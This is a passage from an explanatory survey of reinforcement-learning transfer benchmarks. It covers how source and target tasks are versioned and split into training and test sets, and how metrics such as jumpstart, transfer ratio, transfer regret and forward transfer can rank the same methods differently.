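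Algorithm rankings also depend on which games are used and how long training lasts. Researchers originally trained for 200 million frames, whereas a popular newer test allows 400,000. In the paper's comparison of DQN with a later algorithm, Rainbow, their order can change with the subset of games. Two groups can therefore both report an "Atari" result and disagree about which algorithm is better, without either having made a mistake.

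### The tasks in transfer papers

Researchers studying transfer have built their own tasks, so most of their work has not yet led to arguments over versions. In *Procedural Content Generation*, Müller-Brockhausen, Preuss and Plaat (2021) searched a database of more than 209 million papers and classified 270 on transfer in reinforcement learning. They found no unified benchmark. Most of the 270 papers used their own slightly different version of a known problem and compared the results with a baseline the researchers had chosen themselves.

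Of the 270 papers, 122 used navigation tasks, the most common application, and 79 used a simple grid. Even among the grids, most layouts came with no reference to earlier work. Only 24 papers used OpenAI Gym. The home-made tasks would be difficult to rebuild, since only 15 papers came with source code, although at least 148 outlined the algorithm. Ten papers linked to a website with further material, but eight of those sites had disappeared.

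The papers also differ in what they count as a new task. The source and target differ in how the environment responds to actions in 115 papers, in the goal position in 95, in the starting position in 91, and in the reward in only 29 (a paper can appear in several of these counts). Transfer researchers often treat a moved starting position as a new task, while users of general benchmarks have treated Hopper with and without an extra joint as the same task.

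The researchers also used different measures of success. Müller-Brockhausen and colleagues counted 146 papers that reported reaching a set level of performance sooner, 135 that reported a better start, 123 that reported a higher total reward and 85 that reported a better final performance. Only 27 papers, or 10%, reported all four. Two papers could use the same tasks and still have no measure in common. The survey's main proposed remedy was to generate tasks by program.

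This variety makes results hard to compare, as Taylor and Stone had already pointed out in 2009. In supervised learning, a researcher who uses a standard data set can quote earlier results directly. In reinforcement learning, small differences in how researchers program a task can change learning a great deal, and many researchers never release their tasks. Anyone who wants a comparison must therefore rebuild the rival methods, tune them and run them on their own version of the task.

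The people who do that work have an interest in the outcome, because a poorly tuned rival makes their new method look better than it is. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap* describes how researchers working on Atari reported that their method, SimPLe, outperformed Rainbow when training data were scarce. Another group later showed that a properly tuned Rainbow was significantly stronger. Transfer researchers have a similar incentive to leave the learner trained from scratch poorly tuned, because every weakness in it adds to the apparent gain from transfer.

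He and Xu's more recent count covers only robots and addresses a different question. Of the 185 transfer claims they graded, just three rested on results reported elsewhere or on systems with different hardware, rules or training budgets. In nearly all the others, researchers had run the comparison themselves, as Taylor and Stone said they would have to. This makes results more reliable within each paper, but it doesn't put results from different papers on a common scale, so He and Xu interpret each number only within its own study.

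Something besides the transferred knowledge, such as model size, also differed in 4 of 56 claims from 2017–2021 and in 32 of 125 from 2022–2026. He and Xu caution against reading this increase as a general decline. The later papers include many more that start from models trained on web data, and claims were given the lower level whenever a paper's account was unclear.

### Should a good algorithm work on both versions?

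Perhaps the differences between versions should not matter, and if an algorithm fails on either version of Hopper, the fault lies with the algorithm. Voelcker and colleagues largely agree. They consider it a basic requirement that an algorithm that does well on one environment also does well on others with similar objectives, and they argue that differences in observations and actions should not matter as much as they did.

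There is evidence that algorithms can be much more general than most are now. In *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025) tested a single algorithm, MR.Q, on 118 environments from four benchmarks without changing any settings, and it was competitive with methods designed for particular benchmarks. As an example of how specialised the usual methods are, they note that Rainbow, designed for Atari games, and TD3, designed for simulated robots, have learning rates that differ by a factor of 16.

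Barkley and Fridovich-Keil draw a more pessimistic lesson from the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no algorithm is best on every possible problem. The theorem seems a weak excuse here because it covers all conceivable problems, and two simulated robots that hop forward under the same laws of physics make up a tiny part of that range.

A benchmark's rules can require generality. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) judges each algorithm by the single group of settings that works best across all the environments. Suppose algorithm A scores 90 and 20 on two versions of a task with one group of settings, and 30 and 80 with another. If researchers tune it separately for each version, it averages 85. If they must use the same group for both, its average drops to 55, below that of an algorithm that scores 70 on each version.

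This is a good way to choose between algorithms, but it doesn't make the two versions the same task. Even if every algorithm learned to hop in both, a return of 500 on the DeepMind Hopper, where the maximum is 1,000, would mean something different from a return of 500 on the Gym Hopper. The gain from transfer would still depend on how hard each version is to learn from scratch. A policy trained on the Gym version controls three joints and could not run on the DeepMind robot, which has four, until somebody decided what to do with the extra joint, so moving the policy would itself be a transfer experiment. A benchmark can include both Hoppers, but it should list and score them as separate tasks.

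## Choosing the training tasks and the test tasks

A benchmark that lists its tasks separately still needs a rule for which ones an agent may train on and which ones researchers keep for the test. Researchers have little to decide when there is one source task and one target task, but how they split thousands of related tasks largely determines what the final score means.

### Contexts and task families

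Researchers usually describe a large family of related tasks as a contextual Markov decision process (MDP). *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) defines this as an MDP whose state has two parts: an underlying state, which changes as the agent acts, and a context, which is drawn at the start of each episode and then stays fixed. The context can affect the reward, the transitions, the observations or the starting condition. For the drawer, it might consist of the friction in the rails, the weight of the contents, the height of the handle and the colour of the front. Benchmark designers choose one set of contexts for training and another for testing.

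The generalisation gap is the average return on the training contexts minus the average return on the test contexts. An arm that averages −70 on its training drawers and −110 on new ones has a gap of 40 points. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) consider the gap useful alongside test performance but not a replacement for it. For example, an arm that never opens a drawer scores −200 on both sets, so its gap is zero.

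Convention partly determines what belongs to the context. Suppose the drawer starts each episode open by a random amount. This could be one task with a random start or many tasks, each with a fixed start. *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Irpan and Song, 2019) points out that "memorisation" means something different in each case. An agent may fail on new starting positions of the same drawer, or it may handle those and fail on a drawer with different physics. Testing for either failure is legitimate, but the two tests measure different abilities.

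### Four kinds of split

Suppose the context has only two factors, the friction in the rails (in newtons) and the weight of the drawer. The same family of tasks then allows at least four kinds of split between training and test tasks.

| Split | Training drawers | Test drawers |
|---|---|---|
| Same distribution | 200 random draws, 2–10 N and 1–5 kg | New random draws from the same ranges |
| Interpolation | Friction of 2, 4, 8 or 10 N | Friction of 6 N |
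| Extrapolation | Friction of 2–10 N | Friction of 12–20 N |
| Recombination | Light drawers with stiff rails, heavy drawers with smooth rails | Heavy drawers with stiff rails |

*Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines interpolation and extrapolation by whether the test values fall inside or outside the range of the training values. When several factors vary, a test can do both, for example extrapolating in friction while interpolating in weight. Recombination tests whether an agent that has seen each value separately can handle a new pair. Kirk and colleagues give the example of a robot that has learned the basics of stacking blocks and must stack them in new configurations. They also list related tests, such as stacking more blocks than in training or blocks of a new colour.

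The categories overlap more than they appear to in the table. If drawers vary independently in 20 continuous factors and the agent trains on 200 random drawers, about 18% of new ones drawn the same way will fall outside the training range in at least one factor. A test on the same distribution therefore includes some mild extrapolation.

Kirk and colleagues describe zero-shot generalisation as a class of problems and warn that a method that improves results in some settings could worsen them in others. One method may therefore do best when the "unseen drawers" are newly sampled from the training distribution, and another when their rails are stiffer than those in training.

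### Why no measure of task similarity has won agreement

Extrapolation requires a scale, such as the one for friction, but the distance between a drawer task and a cupboard-door task has no obvious unit. An agreed measure of task similarity would let designers state how far their test tasks are from the training tasks.

The two corridors from the previous section, which Taylor and Stone call hallways, show why such a measure is hard to find. The agent starts at the west end and walks east to a junction, where it can turn north or south into a dead end. It can never leave either dead end once it enters. The agent earns a reward of 1 for every step it spends in the northern dead end in the source task, or in the southern one in the target task.

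Suppose the junction is 20 moves from the start. Each hallway then has 23 states, and the best policies for the two tasks agree in 22 of them. The transitions are identical, and so is the value of walking east from the start. If the junction is 200 moves away, the policies agree in 202 of 203 states, but an agent that copies the source policy still turns north at the junction and earns nothing.

Copying the estimated action values so that the agent can keep learning does not solve the problem by itself. When no reward appears, the standard update lowers the estimate for north towards zero. But the agent learned in the source task that south is worth exactly zero, so south never becomes the preferred choice. The agent finds the reward only if its algorithm sometimes chooses actions at random.

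With some exploration, the old knowledge is partly useful. An agent with the copied values needs little more than 20 steps to reach the junction for the first time, whereas a learner that wanders at random needs 400 on average. Whether the agent with the copied values ends up ahead of one that learns from scratch depends partly on how much it explores and on the adaptation budget, neither of which is a property of the two tasks.

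Researchers have proposed several measures, and each has a weakness:

- Taylor and Stone cite a study from 2005 that proposed three measures of similarity and showed that none was always best.
- The MASTER algorithm learns a model of the target task's transitions and checks how well it predicts data from the source. It would find no difference between the hallways, because their transitions are the same.
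- Another method calculates how well the source task's best policy would do in the target. This is close to what a designer wants to know, but it needs full models of both tasks and may take more computation than learning the target directly.

He and Xu discuss a bound from the theory of classification that helps to explain the difficulty:

target error ≤ source error + ½ × (distance between source and target data) + λ*

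Here λ* is the lowest combined error that any single predictor can achieve on the two tasks. If the same idea is applied loosely to the hallways, the distance is zero because both look the same to the agent. λ* then accounts for the whole problem, because no single choice at the junction is right in both tasks. He and Xu use the bound only as a vocabulary for diagnosing failures. The bound assumes yes-or-no predictions on fixed data, while a robot's mistakes change what it observes next.

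### Should one policy be best on every task?

Irpan and Song propose a principle of unchanged optimality, which would exclude the hallways because it requires one policy to be optimal for every training, validation and test task. Image classification meets this requirement automatically because each picture has its own correct label, so a perfect classifier exists in principle. In reinforcement learning, a policy that is optimal for every task may not exist.

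Some changes between training and test tasks, such as new wall textures in a game, do not affect which action is best. Changes to the physics can affect it without appearing in the observation. In many tasks built on the MuJoCo simulator, the observation contains only the positions and velocities of the robot's joints at one instant, so the strength of gravity cannot be determined from it. A policy that reacts only to the current observation must therefore respond to the same observation in the same way in low and high gravity, although the best actions differ.

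Breaking the principle makes scores hard to interpret. Suppose a benchmark picks one of the two hallways at random for each episode and allows no learning. The best possible policy earns half of what an agent could earn if it knew which hallway it was in, so a score of 50% would look like poor transfer even though no agent could do better.

Irpan and Song describe two ways to restore the principle. Designers can add the context to the observation, such as a sign at the entrance to the hallway, so that a single policy can go north when the sign is red and south when it is blue. They can also let the policy use its history. A robot can infer gravity from a few moments of its own movement, and Irpan and Song cite a policy with memory that learned to encode the physics in its internal state. In the hallways, memory doesn't help in the first episode because nothing before the junction distinguishes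 the tasks. It helps from the second episode onwards if the agent is allowed to keep its memory between episodes.

*Inferring Behavior-Specific Context* cites earlier work in which giving agents direct access to the context did not always help.

A zero-shot benchmark should probably satisfy the principle or, failing that, be published with the best score an agent could achieve given the information it gets. Otherwise, a low score could reflect a failure to generalise, a lack of information, or both. The principle seems too strict for a benchmark with an adaptation budget, because a new goal usually changes the best policy, and coping with that change is much of the point of transfer. For such a benchmark, it would be better to require only that the agent can find out within its budget what has changed.

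Irpan and Song concede that a policy with the best average may be good enough in practice, and that meta-learning, which trains an agent to adapt quickly, replaces the original objective with another. Their analysis covers only test tasks from the training distribution, so it doesn't settle how to handle extrapolation beyond it.

*Invariant Policy Optimization* (Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar, 2020) uses a related idea for training. The method looks for a representation of the observations on which one rule for choosing actions is optimal in all training domains. It generalised better than standard methods in several unseen domains, including ones where a robot opened doors with varying physical properties. No representation of the observations could support such a rule for the two hallways.

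### Atari variants and the effect of combined changes

Results on Atari games suggest that designers who lack a general measure of similarity can't rely on counting the differences between the source and the target.

Many Atari 2600 cartridges came with several variants of a game, which players selected with switches on the console. *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* (Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues, 2022) uses all 72 variants of three games: 32 of Space Invaders, 24 of Breakout and 16 of Freeway. The Space Invaders variants combine five yes-or-no changes: a wider cannon for the player, moving shields, zigzagging bombs, faster bombs and invisible invaders. The games' designers chose the variants to challenge human players, so the researchers could not have tailored them to a favoured method.

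The agents trained on the basic version of each game for 200 million steps and were then tested on the other variants without further learning. An analysis of variance divided the variation in their scores into parts associated with each factor and with combinations of factors. Suppose fast bombs alone lower an agent's score by 20 points and invisible invaders alone lower it by 30. If both together lower it by 80 instead of 50, the two factors interact.

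Interactions between factors were statistically significant in all three games. Every factor except zigzagging bombs also had a significant effect of its own. The strongest factors were the width of the cannon in Space Invaders, the scoring rules in Breakout and the density of traffic in Freeway. The effect of a change also depended on the game. Agents trained from scratch scored very differently in Space Invaders when the invaders were invisible, but an invisible wall in Breakout barely changed their scores.

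The significance levels call for some caution. For each variant, Rusu and colleagues used the three best agents from a search over training settings instead of independent repeated runs, because they lacked the resources for more runs. Analysis of variance assumes independent observations, and selecting the best agents probably understates the natural spread. The exact probabilities therefore mean little, but the effects are large enough that the main finding is likely to hold.

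The choice of source game also mattered, and for many variants the basic version was not the best single source. In all three games, picking at random among the three best sources gave a median score of over 40% of what an agent trained on the variant itself achieved, which was better than always starting from the basic version. However, finding those three sources requires testing the candidates on the variant. A benchmark that names the basic game as the source therefore measures something different from one that lets entrants choose.

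On the timed variants of Breakout, some agents trained only on the basic game beat the reference agents, which had trained on the variant for just as long, so the reference agents' scores were not an upper limit.

In most cases, agents trained on the basic game and then on a variant for 10 million more steps scored higher than they had zero-shot, and higher than agents trained from scratch on that variant for 10 million steps.

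### Generating tasks by program

Procedural generation avoids choosing tasks by hand. In Procgen, a set of 16 video games from OpenAI, a program builds each level from a seed. The standard protocol is to train on 200 fixed levels and test on the full distribution of levels. There are far too many levels to memorise, and every laboratory can recreate the same ones. *Explore-Go* (2024) notes that several environments in Procgen and in Minigrid, a collection of grid worlds, draw training and test tasks from the same distribution.

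Kirk and colleagues argue against building benchmarks purely by procedural generation, because it limits the precision of the research. The seed used to generate a level does not describe the level's content, so level 501 is not a midpoint between levels 500 and 502. Researchers therefore cannot use seeds to test interpolation or extrapolation. When an agent fails on a new level, they also cannot easily tell whether the layout, the colours or the enemies caused the failure. Kirk and colleagues recommend combining generated content with factors that the researcher can control.

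A generator can also produce an enormous number of tasks from a narrow distribution. Suppose a program can produce ten million drawers of different sizes, weights and colours, all with bar handles. An agent could open every unseen drawer from this program and still fail on one with a knob. If many laboratories tune their algorithms on the same generator for years, the result is environment overfitting again, this time to the generator rather than to a single environment.

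Generating levels is a good way to stop agents memorising particular ones, but success on generated levels is weak evidence that an agent will cope with anything the generator's programmers did not think to vary.

### Controlling what changes

Three benchmarks from 2026 give researchers more control over how the training and test tasks differ. One varies the hidden rules, another the appearance, and the third the whole system. Each shows how the choice of split affects the result.

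*TAPE* (Pan, 2026) changes only the rule by which the environment evolves. The agent sees a strip of 32 cells, each 0 or 1. At every step it flips one cell, and then a cellular automaton updates the whole strip. Each cell's new value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The agent has to turn every cell to 0 within 32 steps without being told the rule. The test uses 30 rules that never occur in training.

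Seven learning methods, each run with 20 seeds, succeeded in 6.2% to 8.2% of episodes on the training rules and in 3.6% to 5.6% on the held-out rules. Pan reads the drop as evidence that current algorithms are brittle when the underlying laws change. But 22 of the 30 held-out rules are chaotic, which means they produce irregular patterns. In separate runs, Pan trained two of the methods on a single rule at a time. Both succeeded every time on one stable rule and never on either of two chaotic ones. Some of the drop may therefore come from harder test rules rather than a failure to transfer. The difficulty was unintentional, since an automatic procedure chose the rules to be as diverse as possible.

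The results are also hard to interpret because most of the methods receive only the current strip and the time, which don't identify the rule, so the benchmark violates unchanged optimality for them. A controller that tracks which rules fit the changes observed so far did much better, succeeding in 27.3% of episodes on the training rules and 20.2% on the new ones. It even beat the reference planner, which is given the true rule but searches only a limited number of action sequences and succeeded in 18.7% of episodes. Pan also reports a finer measure, the final distance from the goal, but in the main comparison it always equals one minus the success rate, so it adds no information.

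In *KAGE-Bench*, Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026) keep the rules of a simple platform game fixed and change only how it looks. The agent runs and jumps to the right. The training and test versions in each of 34 pairs differ in one visual respect, so the best behaviour stays the same as long as the agent can make out what is on the screen. They trained PPO, a standard algorithm, on each pair with ten seeds.

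| What changes | Number of pairs | Success with training visuals | Success with test visuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's appearance | 5 | 76% | 60% |
| Distracting objects | 6 | 81% | 56% |
| Background | 10 | 90% | 42% |
| Colour of the layout | 1 | 86% | 32% |
| Lighting effects | 3 | 82% | 16% |
| Image filters | 9 | 83% | 11% |

Filter changes and background changes have no common unit, so the results do not establish that filters are harder. Moving from a black background to random noise eliminated 99% of the successes, but after training on three background images, switching to another image did no harm. The average for backgrounds therefore depends heavily on which pairs of training and test backgrounds the researchers included, and they chose the pairs after a pilot study with the same algorithm.

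The scores are also optimistic in absolute terms, because Cherepanov and colleagues recorded each run's highest success rate at any point in training, separately for the two versions. A user who had never seen the test version would not know when to stop training to get the best score on it. Success rate alone can also mislead. A policy that ignores the screen and always runs and jumps to the right succeeds 59% of the time, although its return is far worse than that of the trained agents.

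*Building2Building* (Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks that differ much more. The agent controls heating, ventilation and air conditioning in 6,000 simulated buildings, 1,000 of each of six types. A house has two controls and a medium-sized office has 36. The benchmark has separate tests for a new goal, new building dynamics, a new set of controls and a new type of building. It describes every building as a network of rooms and equipment in a shared format, which lets one policy handle different numbers of sensors. The shared format supplies the correspondence between tasks, which a fully autonomous agent would have to work out alone.

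The published transfer results cover only part of this design. On 100 unseen houses, agents trained on each house separately did best. General agents trained on many other houses did worse, although they did better with facts such as floor area and year of construction than without them. Both kinds of general agent failed badly on a few houses. In a second experiment, one policy trained on four types of building beat a conventional controller on some of 20 unseen buildings. Taboga and colleagues do not report results for the predefined tests across building types, such as training on shops and testing on small offices.

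Their other results show why such tests need a reference agent trained on the target. With a constant target temperature, PPO agents trained directly on individual shops did not beat the conventional controller in any of the eight shops. The comparison was demanding because the researchers had tuned the controller on the test buildings. If an agent trained on another type of building also failed in these shops, we could not tell from its score whether the cause was poor transfer or a more general difficulty in learning the task.

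### When nobody can list the source tasks

All of these splits require researchers to know what the agent trained on. They can't fully know this for a vision-language-action policy, which takes images and an instruction and outputs a robot's movements. Such a policy is built on a pretrained model that has typically learned from text and images across the internet, and nobody can list everything in that data.

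Stulp and colleagues mention a robot that followed an instruction to move a drink can to a picture of Taylor Swift without specific training for that task. The movement was within the range of its robot training, and the web contains a vast number of pictures of Swift, but the combination was probably new. Whether this counts as transfer to a new task, recombination of familiar parts or simple recognition depends on which training data one includes in the source. The same uncertainty arises when a policy is tested on a new drawer. The policy may never have opened that model with a robot arm, but its vision model may have learned from the manufacturer's catalogue and dozens of videos of people opening it.

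Stulp and colleagues suggest several remedies:

- Benchmarks should specify which objects, tasks and robots belong to the source and which to the target.
- They should label how new each test item is, for example an unseen category or an unseen combination, or at least measure its similarity to the training data.
- Developers should document what their pretraining data cover, so that others can check for overlap.
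- Where a system has separate parts for understanding instructions and producing movements, researchers should test the parts individually before testing the whole.

Stulp and colleagues doubt that the first of these is always feasible. When a model has learned from thousands of kinds of objects and surroundings, it may be impossible to divide them cleanly into old and new. The labels for novelty are hard to assign because, as the hallways illustrate, nobody has a reliable measure of how similar two tasks are. Documentation would help most, but developers may not know what is in their data, or may not want to disclose it.

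A more practical option is to start from a base task and change it in controlled ways. Stulp and colleagues point to ★-Gen, which sorts such changes into a taxonomy and measures how well a policy performs under each. Researchers can then report that success fell from, say, 80% to 50% when a drawer's handle was changed, without knowing everything in the pretraining data. This result does not prove that the handle was new to the model. If the training data included many similar handles, the drop would understate the effect of a new one. Keeping the test tasks hidden prevents developers from deliberately training on them, but very similar tasks may already have been on the web.

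## Measuring the gain from transfer

Laboratories that use the same source and target tasks can run the same experiment and plot learning curves for the transfer agent and an agent trained from scratch. They still have to turn those curves into a score, and the usual scores can rank the same two methods in opposite orders.

### Five measures and a worked example

Suppose the return on a target task runs from 0 for a useless policy to 100 for a perfect one, and three agents learn it:

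- **The scratch learner** rises steadily from 0 to 100 over 1,000 episodes and stays there.
- **Method A**, which has practised on a source task, starts at 40, rises steadily to 90 over 500 episodes, and stays there.
- **Method B**, which has practised on a different source task, starts at 0, rises steadily to 100 over 600 episodes, and stays there.

Unlike real learning curves, these have no noise, so any disagreement about which method is better comes from the measures alone. The table applies the five measures that Taylor and Stone describe.

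| Measure | Scratch | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumpstart (return before any learning on the target) | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Asymptotic performance (final return) | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Total reward over 1,000 episodes (area under the curve) | 50,000 | 77,500 | 70,000 |
| Transfer ratio (gain in total reward relative to scratch) | – | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Time to threshold (episodes to reach a return of 80) | 800 | 400 | 480 |

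The jumpstart takes little compute to measure because it requires no training on the target task, but for the same reason it gives no information about learning. Method B gets no credit, although it masters the task in 600 episodes instead of 1,000.

Asymptotic performance has the opposite fault. B ties with the scratch learner because both end at 100, however long they took. It can also be hard to tell when an agent has stopped improving, and waiting for it to stop may take too long. A researcher who ended this experiment after 500 episodes would see A at 90, B at 83 and the scratch learner at 50, and might conclude that A has the best final performance when it has the worst.

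Total reward reflects both the starting level and the speed of learning, but it depends on when the experiment ends. A has a higher total than B until episode 1,750, after which B's higher final return outweighs A's early lead. After episode 3,750, A's total is also lower than the scratch learner's. Taylor and Stone therefore recommend total reward mainly for tasks with a well-defined duration.

Time to threshold can rank learners differently depending on the threshold. A reaches 80 first but never reaches 95, while B reaches 95 after 570 episodes and the scratch learner after 950. Researchers can report times for a range of thresholds, but that gives another curve instead of a single number.

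Zhu and colleagues add the return after a fixed amount of training, which has the same weakness. After 300 episodes A leads B by 70 to 50, but after 600 B leads by 100 to 90. Zhu and colleagues group the measures by whether they reflect mastery (how well the agent ultimately performs) or generalisation (how quickly it adapts). Time to threshold emphasises mastery when the threshold is close to the optimum and generalisation when it is low. So a benchmark's designers decide which ability to test when they pick the threshold, even if they pick it arbitrarily.

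Zhu and colleagues also propose measuring the knowledge that transfer requires, which they say earlier work had not explicitly discussed. They suggest measuring its amount, such as the number of source tasks, expert policies or demonstrations needed to reach a given level of performance, and its quality, such as whether a method still works when the demonstrator is mediocre. These measures are hard to compare across methods, because five source tasks and 50 demonstrations have no common unit.

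### Three meanings of "transfer ratio"

Even when two papers report a measure with the same name, they may have calculated different things. Taylor and Stone first describe the transfer ratio as the total reward with transfer divided by the total reward without it, which gives 1.55 for method A over 1,000 episodes. Their formula, however, gives the relative gain:

r = (T − S) / S

Here T is the total reward with transfer and S is the scratch learner's total reward, so A's transfer ratio is (77,500 − 50,000)/50,000 = 0.55. Zhu and colleagues use "transfer ratio" for final performance with transfer divided by final performance without it, which makes A's ratio 0.9. Without the definition, a reader therefore can't tell whether a transfer ratio of 0.9 means that transfer nearly doubled the total reward or made the final policy 10% worse.

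In *Visual Transfer between Atari Games using Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, Mittel, Munukutla and Yadav (2018) transferred an agent from Pong to Breakout, two games in which the player moves a paddle to hit a ball. Several copies of the agent trained in parallel, some on Breakout itself and others on Pong frames that a separate network had translated to look like Breakout. The researchers tried four mixtures of the two.

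| Copies on real Breakout : copies on translated Pong | Epochs to threshold | Total reward | Total reward ÷ baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without transfer | 435 | 47,960 | – |
| 3:1 | 357 | 74,932 | 1.56 |
| 2:1 | 319 | 65,376 | 1.36 |
| 1:1 | 746 | 18,400 | 0.38 |
| 1:3 | 872 | 17,403 | 0.36 |

The 3:1 mixture is best by total reward and the 2:1 mixture is best by time to threshold. Breakout had no standard threshold, so Mittel and colleagues chose one. None of the mixtures produced a jumpstart. They report that all the agents eventually converged to the same performance, so the transfer ratio, which Zhu and colleagues define by final performance, would be about 1 for every mixture in the table. The table gives single values without spread, so the difference between the two best mixtures could be noise. The harm from the last two mixtures is much clearer, since they more than halved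 the total reward, but the transfer ratio would not show it.

Relative gain in total reward has two further problems, which the worked example shows.

| Relative gain | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 episodes | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Over 3,000 episodes | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Over 1,000 episodes, with 50 added to every return | 0.275 | 0.20 |

The longer experiment reverses the order of the methods and shrinks both gains, because most of the added episodes come after all the agents have finished learning. Adding 50 to every return halves the gains at 1,000 episodes, although the agents' behaviour does not change. The added points raise both areas equally, so the difference between them stays the same while the denominator doubles. Multiplying every return by a constant does not change the gains. Two laboratories could run the same experiment, record identical actions from the agents,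 and publish different ratios because one gives a bonus at the end of each episode.

Negative returns are a worse problem because they can make an improvement look like a loss. Suppose the drawer-opening arm averages −80 over the experiment with cupboard experience and −140 without it. The formula then gives 60/(−140) = −0.43. Researchers can add a constant to make all the returns positive, but the ratio then depends on the constant they choose.

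Taylor and Stone recognised the problem with added constants and concluded that none of their five measures is suitable for comparing results across domains. They also considered using human transfer as a common standard, by measuring how much the source task helps people learn the target task and comparing that gain with the algorithm's. But this comparison is easy to manipulate. If people are already good at the target task, practice on the source task barely helps them, so an algorithm that starts out very weak can show far more transfer than a human and still play very badly.

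### Scores that compare with the best possible performance

The United States Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran into this problem in its Transfer Learning programme, which began in 2005 and had to compare systems working on different kinds of problem. The programme introduced a measure called transfer regret, which divides the area between the two learning curves by the area of the box that contains them:

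transfer regret = (area with transfer − area without) / ((best performance − worst performance) × length of the experiment)

Despite the name, a higher value is better. In the worked example over 1,000 episodes, the box has an area of 100,000, so A scores 0.275 and B scores 0.20. Adding 50 to every return does not change these scores, because it shifts the curves and the box by the same amount.

Gorski and Laird (2009), in *Evaluating Evaluations*, compared transfer regret with three other measures. One was the ratio of total rewards. Another was the calibrated transfer ratio, which they had proposed themselves in 2007. It uses the area between each curve and the best possible performance:

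calibrated transfer ratio = 1 − (area above the curve with transfer / area above the curve without)

The last measure was average relative reduction, the proportion of training time that transfer saves, averaged over performance levels. For example, B reaches every level in 60% of the time the scratch learner needs, so its average relative reduction is 0.40.

| Measure | A, 1,000 episodes | B, 1,000 episodes | A, 3,000 episodes | B, 3,000 episodes |
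|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative gain in total reward | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Transfer regret | 0.275 | 0.20 | 0.025 | 0.067 |
| Calibrated transfer ratio | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Average relative reduction | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The calibrated ratio has the advantage that B's score stays at 0.40 however long the experiment lasts, because extra episodes add nothing to the area above the curves once B and the scratch learner have both reached 100. A's score keeps falling, because A stays at 90 and every episode adds another ten points to the area above its curve. Average relative reduction doesn't depend on the length of the experiment either, but it covers only the levels that the transfer agent reaches. It therefore leaves out A's failure to get above 90, and A's score is twice B's.

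Gorski and Laird tested the four measures on two small grids. On each, the agent practised walking from the top left corner to a goal in the bottom right corner, and was then tested with the goal just beyond that corner. They expected transfer to help slightly less on the 3 × 3 grid than on the 4 × 4 grid, because the goal moves further relative to the size of the grid. From the 4 × 4 grid to the 3 × 3 grid, the calibrated ratio fell from 0.83 to 0.79 and average relative reduction fell from 0.634 to 0.624, as expected. But the ratio of total rewards rose from 1.22 to 1.42, and transfer regret rose from 0.17 to 0.27. So even with two versions of one toy problem, which version showed more transfer depended on the measure.

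Gorski and Laird take this as evidence for the two measures that fell. That is a little generous, since they judge correctness only by their own expectation and they invented one of the measures. Their argument against transfer regret is stronger. Suppose the best possible average return is 100, and transfer raises one agent's return from 10 to 40 and another's from 70 to 100. Both get a transfer regret of 0.30, although only the second agent has reached the maximum. The calibrated ratio gives them 0.33 and 1. But calculating it requires knowing the best possible performance, which is easy for a small grid and usually impossible for a robot that must walk as fast as it can.

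### Forward transfer in Continual World

Success rates get round this difficulty because they can't exceed 1. Wołczyk, Zając and colleagues, in *Continual World*, train a simulated robot arm on a sequence of 20 tasks, made up of ten Meta-World tasks repeated once, with a million steps for each. Their score for forward transfer to task i is:

FTᵢ = (AUCᵢ − AUCᵢᵇ) / (1 − AUCᵢᵇ)

AUCᵢ is the agent's average success rate while it trains on task i, and AUCᵢᵇ is the same average for a reference agent that learns only that task. The score for task i is (AUCᵢ − AUCᵢᵇ)/(1 − AUCᵢᵇ), which is the calibrated transfer ratio with a best possible performance of 1. If the reference agent averages 0.5 and the transfer agent averages 0.7, the score is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so transfer has closed 40% of the gap between the reference agent and perfect success. The benchmark's overall score is the average over all tasks.

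Wołczyk and colleagues worked out how much transfer to expect. They measured transfer between every pair of the ten tasks. For each task in the sequence, they took the best result from any earlier task, then averaged these results to get 0.46. An agent that remembered everything useful should do at least this well. Neither the seven continual-learning methods nor the simple baseline came close.

| Method | Average success at the end | Forgetting | Forward transfer |
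|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (simply continuing to train) | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| PackNet (reserves part of the network for each task) | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| EWC (protects important network weights) | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.17 |
| Perfect Memory (keeps all earlier experience) | 0.12 | 0.07 | −1.34 |

Fine-tuning and PackNet tie on forward transfer. But by the end of training, the fine-tuned agent has lost nearly all its skills, while the PackNet agent can still do most of the tasks. Choosing a method for a robot that must keep its skills therefore requires other metrics as well.

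The −1.34 for Perfect Memory points to a weakness of the formula. A score cannot exceed 1 but has no fixed lower limit, and it falls fastest on tasks that are easy to learn from scratch. Suppose transfer raises average success from 0.3 to 0.65 on a hard task and lowers it from 0.9 to 0.8 on an easy one. The scores are +0.5 and −1.0, so their average is −0.25, even though average success over the two tasks has risen from 0.6 to 0.725. Applying the formula to the average success rates instead would give +0.31. Wołczyk and colleagues left out trivial tasks, where the denominator would be zero, but other easy tasks can still dominate the average.

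The score also depends on details that have little to do with what the agent has learned. When a robot trained on the same task twice in a row, the measured transfer was sometimes poor. Wołczyk and colleagues traced this mainly to emptying the agent's store of recent experience at each change of task, after which the agent collects new experience by acting at random. Keeping the store, or exploring with the learned policy, improved transfer. They also acknowledge that the score depends on the learning algorithm's settings, because these affect the reference curve.

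### Forward transfer as a jumpstart

Continual World needs a separate reference agent for every task. Powers, Xing and colleagues (2021), in *CORA*, a set of benchmarks for continual reinforcement learning, avoided this because it would roughly double the computation. They compare the agent with itself instead:

Zᵢⱼ = (return on task i after training on task j − return on task i before training on task j) / |highest return on task i during the run|

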